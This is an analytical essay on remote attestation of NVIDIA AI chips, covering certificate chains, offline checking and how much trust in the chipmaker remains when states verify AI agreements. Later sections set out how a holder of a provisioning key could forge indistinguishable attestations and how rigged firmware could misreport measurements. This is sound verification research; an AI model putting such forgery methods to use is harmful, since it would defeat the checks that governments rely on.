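# How much trust in the chipmaker remains when AI chip certificates can be checked offline

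## How an AI chip proves what it is

Remote attestation lets a computing device show someone elsewhere which device it is and which firmware it runs (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip). The device signs a statement, called an attestation, with a secret key that its manufacturer has certified. Cloud customers use attestation before they entrust confidential data to a rented machine, and NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, builds it into its data-centre products. States could also use it to verify an agreement on AI, with one government learning which chips another government's data centres hold and what firmware runs on them. The government doing the checking would be relying on the manufacturer, which issued the certificates and has a home government of its own.

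### Keys, signatures and certificates

Attestation rests on key pairs. A key pair is two large numbers made together: a secret key, which its holder keeps, and a public key, which anyone may have. With the secret key $sk$ the holder computes a signature on a message $m$,

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m),$$

and anyone with the public key $pk$ can run $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma)$, which accepts only if the signature fits both the key and the message. If a single letter of the message changes, the check fails, and nobody knows a practical way to compute a valid signature from the public key alone. So a valid signature shows that someone with access to the secret key signed this exact message. It shows nothing about who or what that someone is.

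Certificates are meant to fill that gap. A certificate is a short statement, signed by its issuer, that a given public key belongs to a given person or device. Checking it requires the issuer's public key, which may come with a certificate from a higher issuer, and so on up. This certificate chain ends at the root key, the topmost signing key, whose public half the checker accepts as the starting point for trust. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes open specifications for data-centre hardware, defines this arrangement (a "public-key infrastructure") as a root key that relying parties trust, plus the machinery for issuing certificates under it.

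The verifier starts with a stored copy of the root public key $pk_0$. It uses $pk_0$ to check the certificate for $pk_1$, then $pk_1$ to check the certificate for $pk_2$, and so on down to the key that signed the attestation. If any signature fails, the chain is invalid. The root key signs its own certificate, so that signature adds no evidence, and the verifier has to get the root key from a source it already trusts.

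### The challenge and the answer

A signed statement about firmware needs a compact way to identify it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called its fingerprint. Two different files practically never have the same fingerprint. As a chip starts up, it computes fingerprints of the firmware it loads and of its security settings. Engineers call these fingerprints measurements.

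To obtain an attestation the verifier picks a fresh random number, known as a nonce, and sends it to the chip. The chip signs the nonce together with its measurements $h_1, \dots, h_k$:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, \; nonce \,\|\, h_1 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, h_k).$$

The verifier then checks the signature and the certificate chain, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the reference values that the chipmaker publishes as correct.

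The nonce prevents replay. Without it, a chip's owner could record one good answer, load different firmware, and send the recording to every later verifier. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* (2026) describes attestation for one of the company's rack systems, where the command for collecting measurements takes an optional 256-bit nonce. If the caller omits it, a management controller inside the equipment generates one. That may be acceptable for an operator checking its own rack, but a verifier who suspects the operator would have to insist on supplying the nonce.

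### NVIDIA's chain, level by level

NVIDIA documents the certificate chains for its networking products in some detail. Its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the NVLink6 switch chip, which connects processors at high speed; the ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network adapters; and BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. Related pages cover the switch tray of the GB200 NVL system, which is the shelf in the rack that holds the switches. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the AI computation, have a separate certificate chain.

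The plainest account of the levels is a table in NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026). It concerns the switch tray's trusted platform module (TPM), a standard type of security chip that holds keys and signs statements about the software with which the tray starts. NVIDIA numbers the levels from the top:

- L1 is the root key, which certifies itself. A central service inside NVIDIA stores and manages it.
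- L2 is an intermediate authority for one family of devices, in this case the tray's TPMs. L1 certifies it, and NVIDIA keeps it at its headquarters.
- L3 is the provisioning authority. Provisioning is the manufacturing step in which a chip gets its device key and the certificate for it, and an L3 key signs those certificates directly. Each manufacturing facility has several L3 authorities.
- L4 is the device key, the secret key unique to one chip. It lies in the TPM and signs the attestations.

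The TPM also contains a second key, which can only decrypt. The TPM's manufacturer, a company other than NVIDIA, certifies this key.

NVIDIA publishes some of the upper certificates, and the published lists show how the chain branches. For the switch tray of another rack system, VR NVL, NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists one root, one L2 authority and four L3 authorities, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. The missing numbers may be reserved, or they may belong to authorities that exist but aren't listed; an outsider cannot tell from the numbers. Each entry includes a fingerprint that a verifier can use to confirm that it holds the right copy. The root on this list has a different name from the one in the TPM table, so no single NVIDIA key covers everything, and a verifier needs the correct root for each kind of product.

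In the TPM the chain stops at L4, but in BlueField-3 it continues to L6. According to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*, levels L1 to L3 come with the card's software image, and L4 is written to write-protected memory during production. Each time the card starts, the hardware root of trust (the fixed circuitry on which every later security step depends) and some early privileged code create L5 and L6 and keep them in memory that empties when the power goes off. L5 contains a fingerprint of the hardware configuration and of the first piece of firmware that can change. L6 contains a fingerprint of the firmware that runs afterwards, and the L6 key signs the attestation. L4 therefore identifies the card, while L5 and L6 record the state in which it started. The number of levels varies by product, and NVIDIA describes a chain that runs to L7 for ConnectX-7.

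Products also differ in where the key is stored, which matters more to a suspicious verifier than the number of levels. On the GB200 switch tray, NVIDIA puts the switch's identity key in an external root of trust, a security part separate from the switch that signs fingerprints of the firmware image in the switch's flash memory. All of these external parts carry certificates under an NVIDIA root, and NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) rules out attestation certificates from anyone else. BlueField-3, however, has spare slots where customers can install their own certificate chains.

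On a GPU, the key is in the processor. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper on two generations of data-centre chips, describes a key fused onto the GPU and a root of trust on the same die. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* adds that the signing key of Blackwell GPUs is "never exposed to software, firmware, or the host system". That claim covers the finished chip but leaves open how much access the factory's equipment had to the key while fusing it.

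Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed the certificate chain of the H100, a Hopper GPU, by modifying NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver to observe its traffic and by reading the company's patents, talks and manuals (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*). They found five certificates, which from the top down are Root, Model, Provisioner, Device Identity and Attestation. The driver supplies the first three and the GPU supplies the last two. The manufacturer burned the device key into the silicon, and the provisioning authority signs the Device Identity Certificate for that key. At start-up the GPU measures certain hardware security fuses, derives a fresh attestation key pair from the results, and certifies it with the device key.

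This closely matches the networking chain: a root, an authority whose name suggests it covers a product model, a provisioning authority, a device certificate, and one certificate made at start-up. The GPU description is still a reconstruction. For instance, Gu and colleagues could not determine which of the GPU's internal processors generates the attestation report, because NVIDIA's patents point to one and a company presentation to another. The list of certificates is more certain, since every verifier receives them during a check. NVIDIA states that each factory has several provisioning authorities for the switch tray's TPM, and the matching names make it reasonable to guess that the same is true for GPUs.

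Gu and colleagues also describe the steps of a complete H100 check. The verifier first replaces the root certificate supplied by the driver with its own stored copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root with a false chain beneath it. It checks the signatures on the certificates and queries an NVIDIA server to find out whether the company has revoked any of them, meaning that they should no longer be accepted. Then it requests the attestation report, which holds 64 measurement records, and checks its signature. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, fetches NVIDIA's files of reference values for those versions, checks NVIDIA's signatures on the files, and compares the records with the reference values. The GPU fails if any record differs from the permitted values.

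### What states would want from this

If two governments agree to limit how much computing power goes into training AI models, or to keep large clusters of chips under certain rules, each will want evidence that the other complies. AI chips are a natural thing to check because they are physical, countable and necessary for large training runs. But inspectors inside a data centre may see commercial and military secrets, and no government will want them there every week. A chip's signature can instead be sent electronically, and it reveals little beyond the chip's identity and firmware.

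The prover is the state or company whose chips are checked, and the verifier is the party that checks them. A declared chip is one that the prover has reported to the verifier under the agreement. If the prover declares 10,000 chips, the verifier can send out 10,000 nonces and expect 10,000 answers under different device keys. One chip cannot answer for two, as long as each device key exists in only one chip. An agreement could also require firmware that logs a chip's use or limits its connections to other chips, and the fingerprints in the attestation would be the evidence that the declared chips run it. The fingerprints do not show which model a chip is training.

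The prover and the verifier both depend on a third party, the chipmaker. NVIDIA's networking documentation uses terms from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, and in those terms NVIDIA has two roles. As "Endorser" it vouches for the devices, and as "Reference Value Provider" it publishes the measurements that count as correct. NVIDIA therefore decides both which keys belong to genuine chips and which firmware is correct. A bank that rents GPUs can accept this because it has already chosen NVIDIA and has no particular reason to think the company would deceive it. Governments that negotiate over AI have to plan for the possibility that one of them will pressure the chipmaker, and the danger depends on which one does.

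The first case is a chipmaker that answers to the prover's government. If China verified American data centres full of NVIDIA chips, it would be relying on certificates issued by an American company, which Washington could order or persuade to help a false declaration pass. NVIDIA could enable something other than a genuine chip to answer a challenge, supply chips that never appear in any declaration, or publish reference values that match firmware with the agreed limits removed. Every signature would still verify.

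When the chipmaker answers to the verifier's government, as when the United States verifies NVIDIA chips in China, the risk falls mainly on the prover, because the company has no motive to hide Chinese violations. The chipmaker could sign firmware that passes every check but also leaks data to American intelligence. It could also help fabricate an attestation that appears to come from a Chinese chip and shows forbidden firmware, or revoke the certificates of compliant chips so that the other parties to the agreement see them fail. China would then have to prove its innocence against evidence that looks cryptographically sound.

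An agreement between rivals has to hold up when each side assumes that the other will use whatever it controls, so these concerns matter even without evidence that NVIDIA has done such things or would. If the agreement covers NVIDIA chips on both sides, both situations exist at once. The answers from Virginia and from Inner Mongolia depend on the same root key, and China has reason to distrust it in either place. Chips from a Chinese manufacturer would put the United States in the same position.

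## What checking certificates offline takes away from the chipmaker

The H100 check that Gu and colleagues reconstructed contacts NVIDIA twice while it runs, once for revocation status and once for reference values. The cryptography doesn't require either contact, because NVIDIA signs both kinds of data. A verifier can collect them in advance and later confirm offline that nobody has altered them. Some of NVIDIA's own products partly support such an offline check.

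### Four arrangements

NVIDIA runs three attestation services, defined in its licence terms for confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data from whoever operates the machine (NVIDIA, 2026). The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) receives a device's evidence, compares it with reference values and returns a signed pass-or-fail report. The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service publishes those reference values. The third service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to report whether a certificate is valid, revoked or unknown.

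With the remote service, software next to the GPU collects the evidence, and NRAS checks it and sends the customer a verdict signed by NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* presents this as the safest choice. That is reasonable for a bank that rents GPUs, because NVIDIA's data are always current and the bank has fewer chances to make a mistake. A verifier who distrusts NVIDIA would probably rank the options in the reverse order.

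The local verifier moves the comparison to the customer's own machine, but according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, it still uses the RIM and OCSP services. The machine therefore depends on NVIDIA as much as before. If it has no outside connection, the revocation query gets no answer and the check fails. Intel's Trust Authority service, which attests Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs together, has the same dependence. Its optional local verifier for the GPUs replaces the verdict from NRAS but gets all its reference values and certificate statuses from NVIDIA (Intel, 2026).

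An on-site cache keeps copies of those data close to the machines that need them. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends the company's version, Trust Outpost, for sites with strict rules on where data may go and for air-gapped systems, which have no link to outside networks. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. They also configure it with an account key. NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)* explains that the cache uses this key to log in to NVIDIA's services. So the GPUs behind the cache can be cut off from the internet, but the cache has to reach NVIDIA at least occasionally.

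NVIDIA's attestation software had to change before a cache could work well. A verifier can put a new nonce in an OCSP query, and the answer must then contain the same nonce, which proves that NVIDIA just produced the answer. An answer cached earlier cannot contain that nonce. NVIDIA's *Release/v2.3.0*, an update to the software, let users turn the nonce off for local GPU checks and set other addresses for the RIM and OCSP services. NVIDIA gives no reason for either change in the release, but a cache needs both.

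The last option in NVIDIA's integration guide is Trust Outpost. One arrangement remains, in which the verifier stores everything it needs and fetches nothing during the check. NVIDIA sells no product for this, as far as its guide shows, but most of the material is available. NVIDIA (2023) lists its device root and intermediate certificates on a website, and IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api* describes how anyone can get an index of the RIM service's files and download them.

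### The offline check, step by step

Offline here means without contact with the chipmaker. The verifier still needs a line to the chip, usually through the prover's network.

1. Choose a fresh nonce and send it to the chip. The nonce comes from the verifier's own random-number generator.
2. Receive the attestation report and the certificate chain. Both come from the prover's machine, so the verifier trusts nothing in them yet.
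3. Check the chain from the stored root down, ignoring the root certificate that the prover sent. The stored root comes from NVIDIA's certificate site, and the verifier should have confirmed its fingerprint by a second route, such as a copy that another government obtained separately.
4. Look up the certificates in the stored revocation data. These come from NVIDIA with its signature and a date, and the verifier decides what age it will tolerate.
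5. Check the signature on the report with the public key from the lowest certificate, and confirm that the report contains the nonce from step 1. NVIDIA's software also tests whether the firmware identifier in the certificate chain matches the report. All the inputs are already in hand.
6. Read the driver and firmware versions from the report, take the stored reference files for those versions, and check NVIDIA's signatures on them. The files come from the RIM service. For its networking products, NVIDIA signs reference values under a root of their own, which the verifier has to store as well.
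7. Compare the measurements in the report with the reference values in those files.
8. Compare the chip's identity with the prover's declaration, and with the chips that have already answered in this round. The declaration comes from the prover under the agreement, and the record of earlier answers is the verifier's own.

A commercial customer has little use for step 8, because it cares about the machine it is renting, not a count. NVIDIA's services and software already perform the other seven steps. Passing all eight steps shows only that a certified key signed a fresh report of approved measurements for a declared chip.

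The stored files expire at different times. In a sample result for a Blackwell GPU in Intel's documentation, the device's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, the conventional date for a certificate that never expires. The certificates for the two sets of reference values expire in October and December 2027. A verifier that stored those files would need new copies by then, and a clock that the prover cannot change to check whether they have expired.

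The verifier may need new copies of the reference values much sooner, because NVIDIA publishes them separately for each driver and firmware version. If the prover installs a version that came out after the verifier's last download, the verifier won't have the reference values for the comparison in step 6. An agreement could avoid this by fixing a list of permitted versions and a notice period before anyone installs a new one.

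### Powers that depend on a live connection

A chipmaker can cut off a verifier that depends on its online services. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 its three attestation services would require an API key (an access code tied to an account), and that it would slow down requests without one. Commercial use also requires a paid licence. NVIDIA could therefore close a foreign verifier's account, by choice or on the orders of a government, and checks that depend on the services would stop or become very slow. For example, when Intel's Trust Authority relies on NRAS and NRAS is unavailable, it returns an error and no result. If a verifier has stored everything it needs for offline checks, closing its account prevents the next update, but the verifier can keep checking with the data it has.

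The chipmaker also loses the power to return a false verdict. NRAS could sign "pass" for a GPU with forbidden firmware, and a verifier who keeps only the verdict would have nothing to examine afterwards. The local verifier removes only part of this power. NVIDIA no longer issues the verdict, but it learns from each OCSP query which certificate is being checked. During the check, it could answer "revoked" for one compliant chip, or "good" for one whose certificate it had revoked. If the verifier uses data already in storage, NVIDIA has to falsify the data before it knows which chips the verifier will challenge.

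Accounts let NVIDIA treat verifiers differently. It could give the US government a true answer about a certificate and the Chinese government a false one, and neither would see the other's answer. Storing the data offline doesn't prevent this, because NVIDIA could give each government a different file. But the two governments can compare fingerprints of their files. If they find conflicting reference values for the same firmware version, both signed by NVIDIA, either government could publish them as evidence. Revocation data are harder to compare because a certificate's status may have changed between downloads, so the governments would need copies with the same date.

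Checking certificates offline also leaves NVIDIA without a record of the checks. NVIDIA states in its licence terms that its attestation services may collect a customer's IP address and the certificates that uniquely identify the customer's GPUs. (The terms also mention the "device unique identity key pair", which presumably means only the public key, since the private key is supposed to stay in the chip.) If China used these services to check American data centres, NVIDIA would learn which chips China was checking, when and how often, and the American government could ask the company for the records.

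However, filling the store can reveal the same information to the chipmaker. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes OCSP as a query about particular certificates. A verifier with 10,000 declared GPUs would have to submit 10,000 device certificates to get their statuses, and NVIDIA would then have the whole declaration. A list of every revoked certificate would be better, because the verifier could download it without naming the chips it is checking. An agreement would have to require the chipmaker to publish such a list.

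| Power of the chipmaker | Remote service | Local verifier | On-site cache | Everything stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse service | At every check | At every check | When the cache needs new data | Only when the verifier updates its store |
| Return a false verdict | Yes | Not directly, but live answers can steer the result | Only through the data it supplies | Only through data supplied before the check |
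| Treat verifiers differently | Yes, unseen | Yes, through its answers | When it sends new data | Possible, but verifiers can compare their files |
| See who checks what | Every check | Every status query | Whatever the cache requests | Nothing during a check |

The on-site cache is close to full storage in the table, but its position depends on who controls it. If the prover's data centre runs the cache, the prover decides when to refresh it. The prover cannot forge NVIDIA's signatures, but it can keep serving old statuses after NVIDIA has revoked a key. A user raised this danger in a request to NVIDIA for better support, titled *Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, and pointed out that the company documented neither a caching strategy nor a recommended refresh interval. A state verifier would have to run the cache itself, or at least reject data above a certain age.

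### What stays with the chipmaker

NVIDIA still writes everything in the store. The signature on a reference file shows only that the file came from NVIDIA and hasn't been changed since. If NVIDIA lists firmware without the agreed limits, the offline check accepts it, just as NRAS would. The verifier does gain a fixed copy of each file that it can keep and study. It could demand the source code behind each fingerprint, build the firmware itself, and see whether the result matches. This would take a lot of effort, depend on NVIDIA's cooperation, and work only for software that produces the same file each time someone builds it.

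Revocation leaves NVIDIA with more discretion, since it decides which certificates to revoke and when to announce it. It could revoke the certificates of compliant chips, or leave a key valid after learning that it was stolen. It can also suspend a certificate. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes a warning that appears when the reason for a revocation is a "hold", a status that the general standard for certificates lets an issuer lift. A verifier with stored data can at least delay the effect of an abusive revocation. If the latest update lists 3,000 compliant chips as revoked, the verifier can keep checking against the earlier list while it asks for an explanation.

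An omission from a revocation list is much harder to catch, because the verifier can't tell from the list that a name is missing and would need independent evidence of the theft.

### The cost of old data

Checking offline makes the verifier less dependent on the chipmaker, but the verifier learns about revocations later. Suppose it downloads a revocation list on 1 January. On 2 January NVIDIA learns that someone has extracted a device key from a chip and revokes the certificate. On 1 April the holder of the stolen key answers a challenge. The verifier accepts the answer because the certificate chain and signature are valid and its list, now three months old, doesn't include the revocation. A live query would have returned "revoked" once NVIDIA had updated its service.

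More generally, a list that is $a$ days old misses every revocation from the past $a$ days. A verifier who renews the list every $T$ days learns of a revocation up to $T$ days late, and on average $T/2$ days late if revocations are spread evenly. The time before NVIDIA notices the theft comes on top:

$$t_{\text{exposed}} = t_{\text{discovery}} + t_{\text{stale}}.$$

If NVIDIA takes 60 days to discover that a key is in the wrong hands, quarterly updates leave that key usable for up to 150 days. Live checking would shorten this only to 60 days. The device certificates in Intel's sample never expire, so a stolen key stays usable until a revocation reaches the verifier.

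Ninety days is a long time by NVIDIA's own standard. The sample OCSP response in its documentation is dated 11 September 2024 and gives the next update as the same time the following day. A verifier that followed such dates strictly would reject a stored response after 24 hours, so to work offline for 90 days it has to override them and set its own age limit. The same problem appears in NVIDIA's licence terms, which require customers who cache its data for their own users to publish how often they do so and state that NVIDIA may update more frequently.

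Old reference values cause a similar error. If NVIDIA finds a flaw in a firmware version and withdraws its approval, a verifier with the earlier files will still accept that version. Old files can also make a verifier wrongly reject a chip. If the chip's certificate was on hold on the day of the download, the chip will keep failing the check after NVIDIA lifts the hold.

How much the delay matters depends on the agreement. A stolen key that adds one fictitious chip to a declaration of 10,000 changes little. A delay of three months could be serious if the verifier relies on attestation to stop a particular training run, because the run may be over by the time the list arrives. Frequent downloads shorten the delay, and they reveal little if the verifier downloads the complete list, since NVIDIA learns only that it fetched the same file as everyone else. The two governments could also let a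 neutral body fetch the list every day and pass it to both. That body couldn't forge a list, and if it held one back, both governments would notice that the day's file was missing.

### Fleet Intelligence and the return of the vendor

Meanwhile NVIDIA is moving towards live checks that it runs itself. Its Fleet Intelligence service monitors data-centre GPUs through an agent, a small program that operators install on their servers. According to NVIDIA, the agent collects signed measurements from each GPU, daily or on demand, and sends them to NRAS, which returns a pass or fail to the Fleet Intelligence service. The agent also reports temperature, power use, errors and how busy the GPUs are. The agent is open source and cannot change a machine's configuration.

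The software was optional when NVIDIA introduced it in 2025, and the company stressed that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware or kill switches. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that the software could do much against smuggling, because an operator could decline to install it.

Some operators are losing that choice. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out AI computing power, so on this wording the rule doesn't cover every cloud provider outside the United States. NVIDIA says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The company says the tool currently covers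 more than 100,000 GPUs, and that it will continue to check shipments at customers' sites in person. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reported that the announcement came a day before NVIDIA's chief executive was due to meet congressional committees about chips diverted to China.

Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) noted that nobody outside the company yet knew when the requirement would start, which generations of chips it would cover, or what would happen to a provider who refused. The chip generation matters because Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper GPUs but attests only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For an H100, which is a Hopper GPU, the service as NVIDIA has described it would produce no signed proof of identity. In NVIDIA's description, the signed evidence covers a GPU's authenticity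 and configuration but not its location, so the location presumably depends on software that runs on the operator's own server.

Press accounts differ on who verifies the products. NVIDIA writes that customers verify their products, while TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* says NVIDIA verifies them during the Bureau's inspections. NVIDIA's technical description fits TechRadar's account better, at least for verifying identity, because the customer installs the agent but NRAS, NVIDIA's attestation service, determines whether the GPU passes.

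Having NVIDIA give the verdict is convenient for the American government, because the company is subject to American law. A Chinese verifier would get little from a pass issued by NRAS, because it would have only NVIDIA's word for the result. The neoclouds will send daily reports on their fleets to NVIDIA, a foreign company that prepares them for audits by a foreign government. The reporting requirement doesn't prevent offline checks, because a GPU that reports to Fleet Intelligence can still sign a nonce from someone else. But it gives NVIDIA more information and live control, and an offline check by another state reduces neither.

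## What a valid certificate chain proves and what it assumes

Suppose an American data centre has declared 10,000 H100s, and a Chinese verifier runs the offline check on one of them. All eight steps pass. The cryptography alone shows that, after the verifier generated its nonce, someone with access to a secret key certified under this root signed that nonce together with these measurements. NVIDIA makes a broader claim to customers, that attestation proves a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware.

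The signature could come from the H100 or from a server in another city. The measurements may also be older than the signature. IETF's *RFC 9334*, a general architecture for remote attestation, explains that a matching nonce shows the signature is recent but not when the measurements were taken. A chip could take its measurements at start-up in March and sign them in June.

### Four further premises

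The verifier wants to conclude that the declared chips do the prover's AI computing as reported. For that it needs four premises that the signature doesn't supply:

1. **The chipmaker certifies only genuine chips.** If it also certified an extra device key, an ordinary server could pass as an H100.
2. **Only the chip holds its device key.** If someone kept a key copy, that person could answer in the chip's place.
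3. **The hardware and firmware report truthfully.** The measurements have to describe what the chip really runs, and the reference values have to belong to firmware that follows the agreement.
4. **The prover has presented every relevant chip.** A chip that nobody declared never receives a challenge.

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) gives a similar list for blockchain developers who rely on chips with protected areas for secret computation. Its six assumptions are that the design is secure, the factory followed it, nobody learned the chip's root secret during manufacturing, nobody can cheaply extract that secret afterwards, computations don't leak data, and nobody can forge attestations. The last includes the assumption that the manufacturer doesn't know the attestation keys. The list omits the fourth premise, presumably because a blockchain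 project, unlike a state, doesn't have to worry about machines that stay off its network.

Much of the evidence for these premises comes from the chipmaker. NVIDIA states that only the attesting devices in its GB200 switch system know their identity keys. In the IETF's architecture, a manufacturer can make the same claim by signing a device's certificate, vouching that the secret key exists only inside the hardware. A verifier can confirm that the manufacturer signed the certificate, but not that the key exists only inside the hardware.

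Researchers who design attestation systems usually take the premises as given. *TrustMee* (2026) describes evidence that comes with its own verification code and treats both as possibly hostile, but it assumes that the certificate infrastructure is secure and that the hardware never signs false measurements. These assumptions make sense for a cloud customer worried about the cloud provider. In *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology for protecting rented virtual machines, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead describe the technology as exchanging trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one".

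The standards bodies aren't trying to remove this dependence. *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), a draft update to the IETF's architecture, still has the verifier receive endorsements and reference values as inputs. Fossati works at NVIDIA.

Firmware flaws can also expose attestation keys. Asad and colleagues report that researchers combined several such flaws in an early generation of AMD's protected processors to extract the secret from which those keys derive. The researchers could then forge attestation reports.

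### The indistinguishability argument

An extra device key is hard to detect because the person who makes it can follow the same procedure as the factory. Let $sk_{PA}$ be the secret key of a provisioning authority, and let $C$ be the certificates from the root down to that authority. For a genuine chip with identity $id$, the factory and the chip between them compute

$$(pk, sk) \leftarrow \mathrm{KeyGen}, \qquad cert = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{PA},\; id \,\|\, pk), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk,\; n \,\|\, h).$$

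KeyGen produces a random key pair, $n$ is the verifier's nonce and $h$ stands for the measurements. The verifier ends up with

$$T = (C,\; id,\; pk,\; cert,\; n,\; h,\; \sigma).$$

Now take someone who has $sk_{PA}$ and an ordinary computer, but no chip:

1. They choose an unused identity $id'$ in the factory's format.
2. They run KeyGen to get a key pair $(pk', sk')$.
3. They sign a certificate for $id'$ and $pk'$ with $sk_{PA}$.
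4. When the nonce arrives, they take measurements $h'$ from the published reference values or from a genuine chip of the same model, and sign $n$ and $h'$ with $sk'$.

The verifier receives $T' = (C, id', pk', cert', n, h', \sigma')$. Each part of $T'$ comes from the same procedure as the matching part of $T$, so $T$ and $T'$ have the same probability distribution. Let $D$ be any decision rule that looks only at the root, the chain, the attestation and the challenge. Then

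$$\Pr[D(T) = \text{accept}] = \Pr[D(T') = \text{accept}].$$

A rule that accepts 99% of genuine chips therefore also accepts 99% of forgeries, so no rule can reject every forgery without rejecting every genuine chip. Longer keys or a better signature scheme wouldn't help, because the forger never breaks a signature. A fresh nonce wouldn't help either, because the forger holds $sk'$ and can sign any nonce. To forge the H100's additional start-up certificate, the forger needs only one more key pair and one more signature.

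A forged certificate is indistinguishable from a genuine one only if the forger copies the factory's practices, including how it numbers chips and generates keys. The chipmaker knows these practices, but a thief who has stolen only the provisioning key might pick a serial number from a range the factory never used, which a careful verifier could notice.

In a chain like the one NVIDIA uses for its switch trays, someone with any one of a factory's L3 keys can forge a certificate without the root key.

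A forger needs little hardware, as an experiment with a different purpose shows. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) set out to tie records of an AI agent's actions to the state of the machine that ran it, using a software emulator of a TPM on a single workstation. His verifier accepted a fresh statement from the emulator as "Attested", and caught both a changed measurement and a replayed answer. It didn't check a manufacturer's certificate chain, and Sokolov doesn't claim that emulation gives a hardware guarantee. But the chain would also pass if a provisioning authority certified the emulator's key.

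*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, makes a similar argument, warning that nothing in attestation protocols stops a spy agency and a manufacturer from producing valid attestations together. The survey adds that such a conspiracy couldn't necessarily decrypt data in protected environments that are already running. It could only add a fake environment to a network, possibly without detection. That limit might reassure a bank, but it doesn't help a state that counts declared chips, because fake chips are what the state needs to detect.

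### What would break the argument

The argument covers only rules based on the root, the chain, the attestation and the challenge. A verifier with other information may be able to tell $T$ from $T'$.

A verifier could keep a list of individual device keys and accept no others. The IETF recommends something like this when a verifier wants to trust specific devices instead of everything a manufacturer might certify. The verifier then has to learn which keys belong on the list, either by asking the manufacturer or by analysing each device. If it asks the manufacturer, it must again trust the manufacturer not to include extra keys, although the manufacturer would have to add them before the list closed.

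If the verifier accepted only certificates in a public log from which nobody can delete entries, any extra device key it accepted would have an entry there. That entry would look like one for a real chip, so someone would also have to count the chips that left the factory and compare that count with the number of entries.

A deadline for signing the nonce would not by itself stop a forger, because an ordinary processor can sign at least as fast as a GPU. To rule out ordinary processors, the verifier would have to attach a calculation so large that only an AI chip could finish it in time. The forger would then need a real AI chip, but could use one that the prover never declared.

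Physical access gives the verifier the most direct evidence, because an inspector can connect to a particular device and observe its response. The inspector could also give the chip a certificate from the verifier's own certificate authority, if the product allows it. BlueField-3 allows this, but the external roots of trust in NVIDIA's switch trays do not.

### Genuine chips that misreport

Even if the chip is genuine, the prover has declared it, and only the chip holds its key, the report can still be false, because the chipmaker designs the hardware, signs the firmware and writes the reference values.

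The reference values are the easiest to misuse, since the chipmaker only has to list as acceptable some firmware that lacks the agreed limits. Asad and colleagues note that a measurement identifies software but does not show how it behaves. The verifier therefore depends on whoever decided that the measurement was good. The reference files that NVIDIA publishes for its GPUs cover firmware, hardware settings and the chip's state during operation, as well as "signed opaque data", which the company describes as proprietary structures.

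In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying the GPU. The reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of its fuses and of two kinds of firmware, one stored on the card and one loaded by the driver. It added that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't directly check the driver itself, which runs on the host computer.

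NVIDIA's repair of some faulty Hopper GPUs shows how much discretion this leaves the chipmaker. NVIDIA permanently switched off faulty memory channels by programming fuses, which changed the chips' measurements and made the cards fail attestation with some driver versions. It told customers that the failures resulted from an intentional change and were not a security vulnerability. There is no reason to doubt that, but a state verifier that saw several hundred declared GPUs fail this way would have to decide whether to accept the same explanation, and the evidence for it would come from NVIDIA.

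The chipmaker could also use a subtler method and sign a special version of the firmware. Under secure boot, a chip runs only firmware signed by an approved party, normally the chipmaker. This stops the prover from loading modified firmware on its own, but the chip would still run the chipmaker's version.

When the chip starts up, its fixed code measures the first piece of changeable firmware, which then measures the next. If that first piece were rigged, it could load forbidden code and record the fingerprint of the permitted code. Its own fingerprint would still be correct, because the fixed code measured it. The chipmaker would therefore have to list the rigged version as acceptable, or ship it to everyone and leave the extra function dormant until a signal activated it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation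 RAND, describes this as firmware attesting to itself and compares it to a compiler (a program that turns source code into software) that conceals its own malicious additions.

A chipmaker that controls the hardware could falsify measurements without a rigged file or firmware version. The circuit that takes the measurements could return the expected values whatever the chip was running, and no measurement covers that circuit. The IETF uses "root of trust" for a component about which the device produces no evidence, so the verifier has to rely on someone's endorsement. Bellemare distinguishes a flawed design from a factory that departs from a good one, and the verifier has to rule out both.

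The chipmaker could also understate a chip's speed. If an agreement limits total computation and the verifier calculates that total from published specifications, a chip that runs 30% faster than specified would give the prover 30% more computation than the verifier counted. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new devices with known ones, which would catch large discrepancies.

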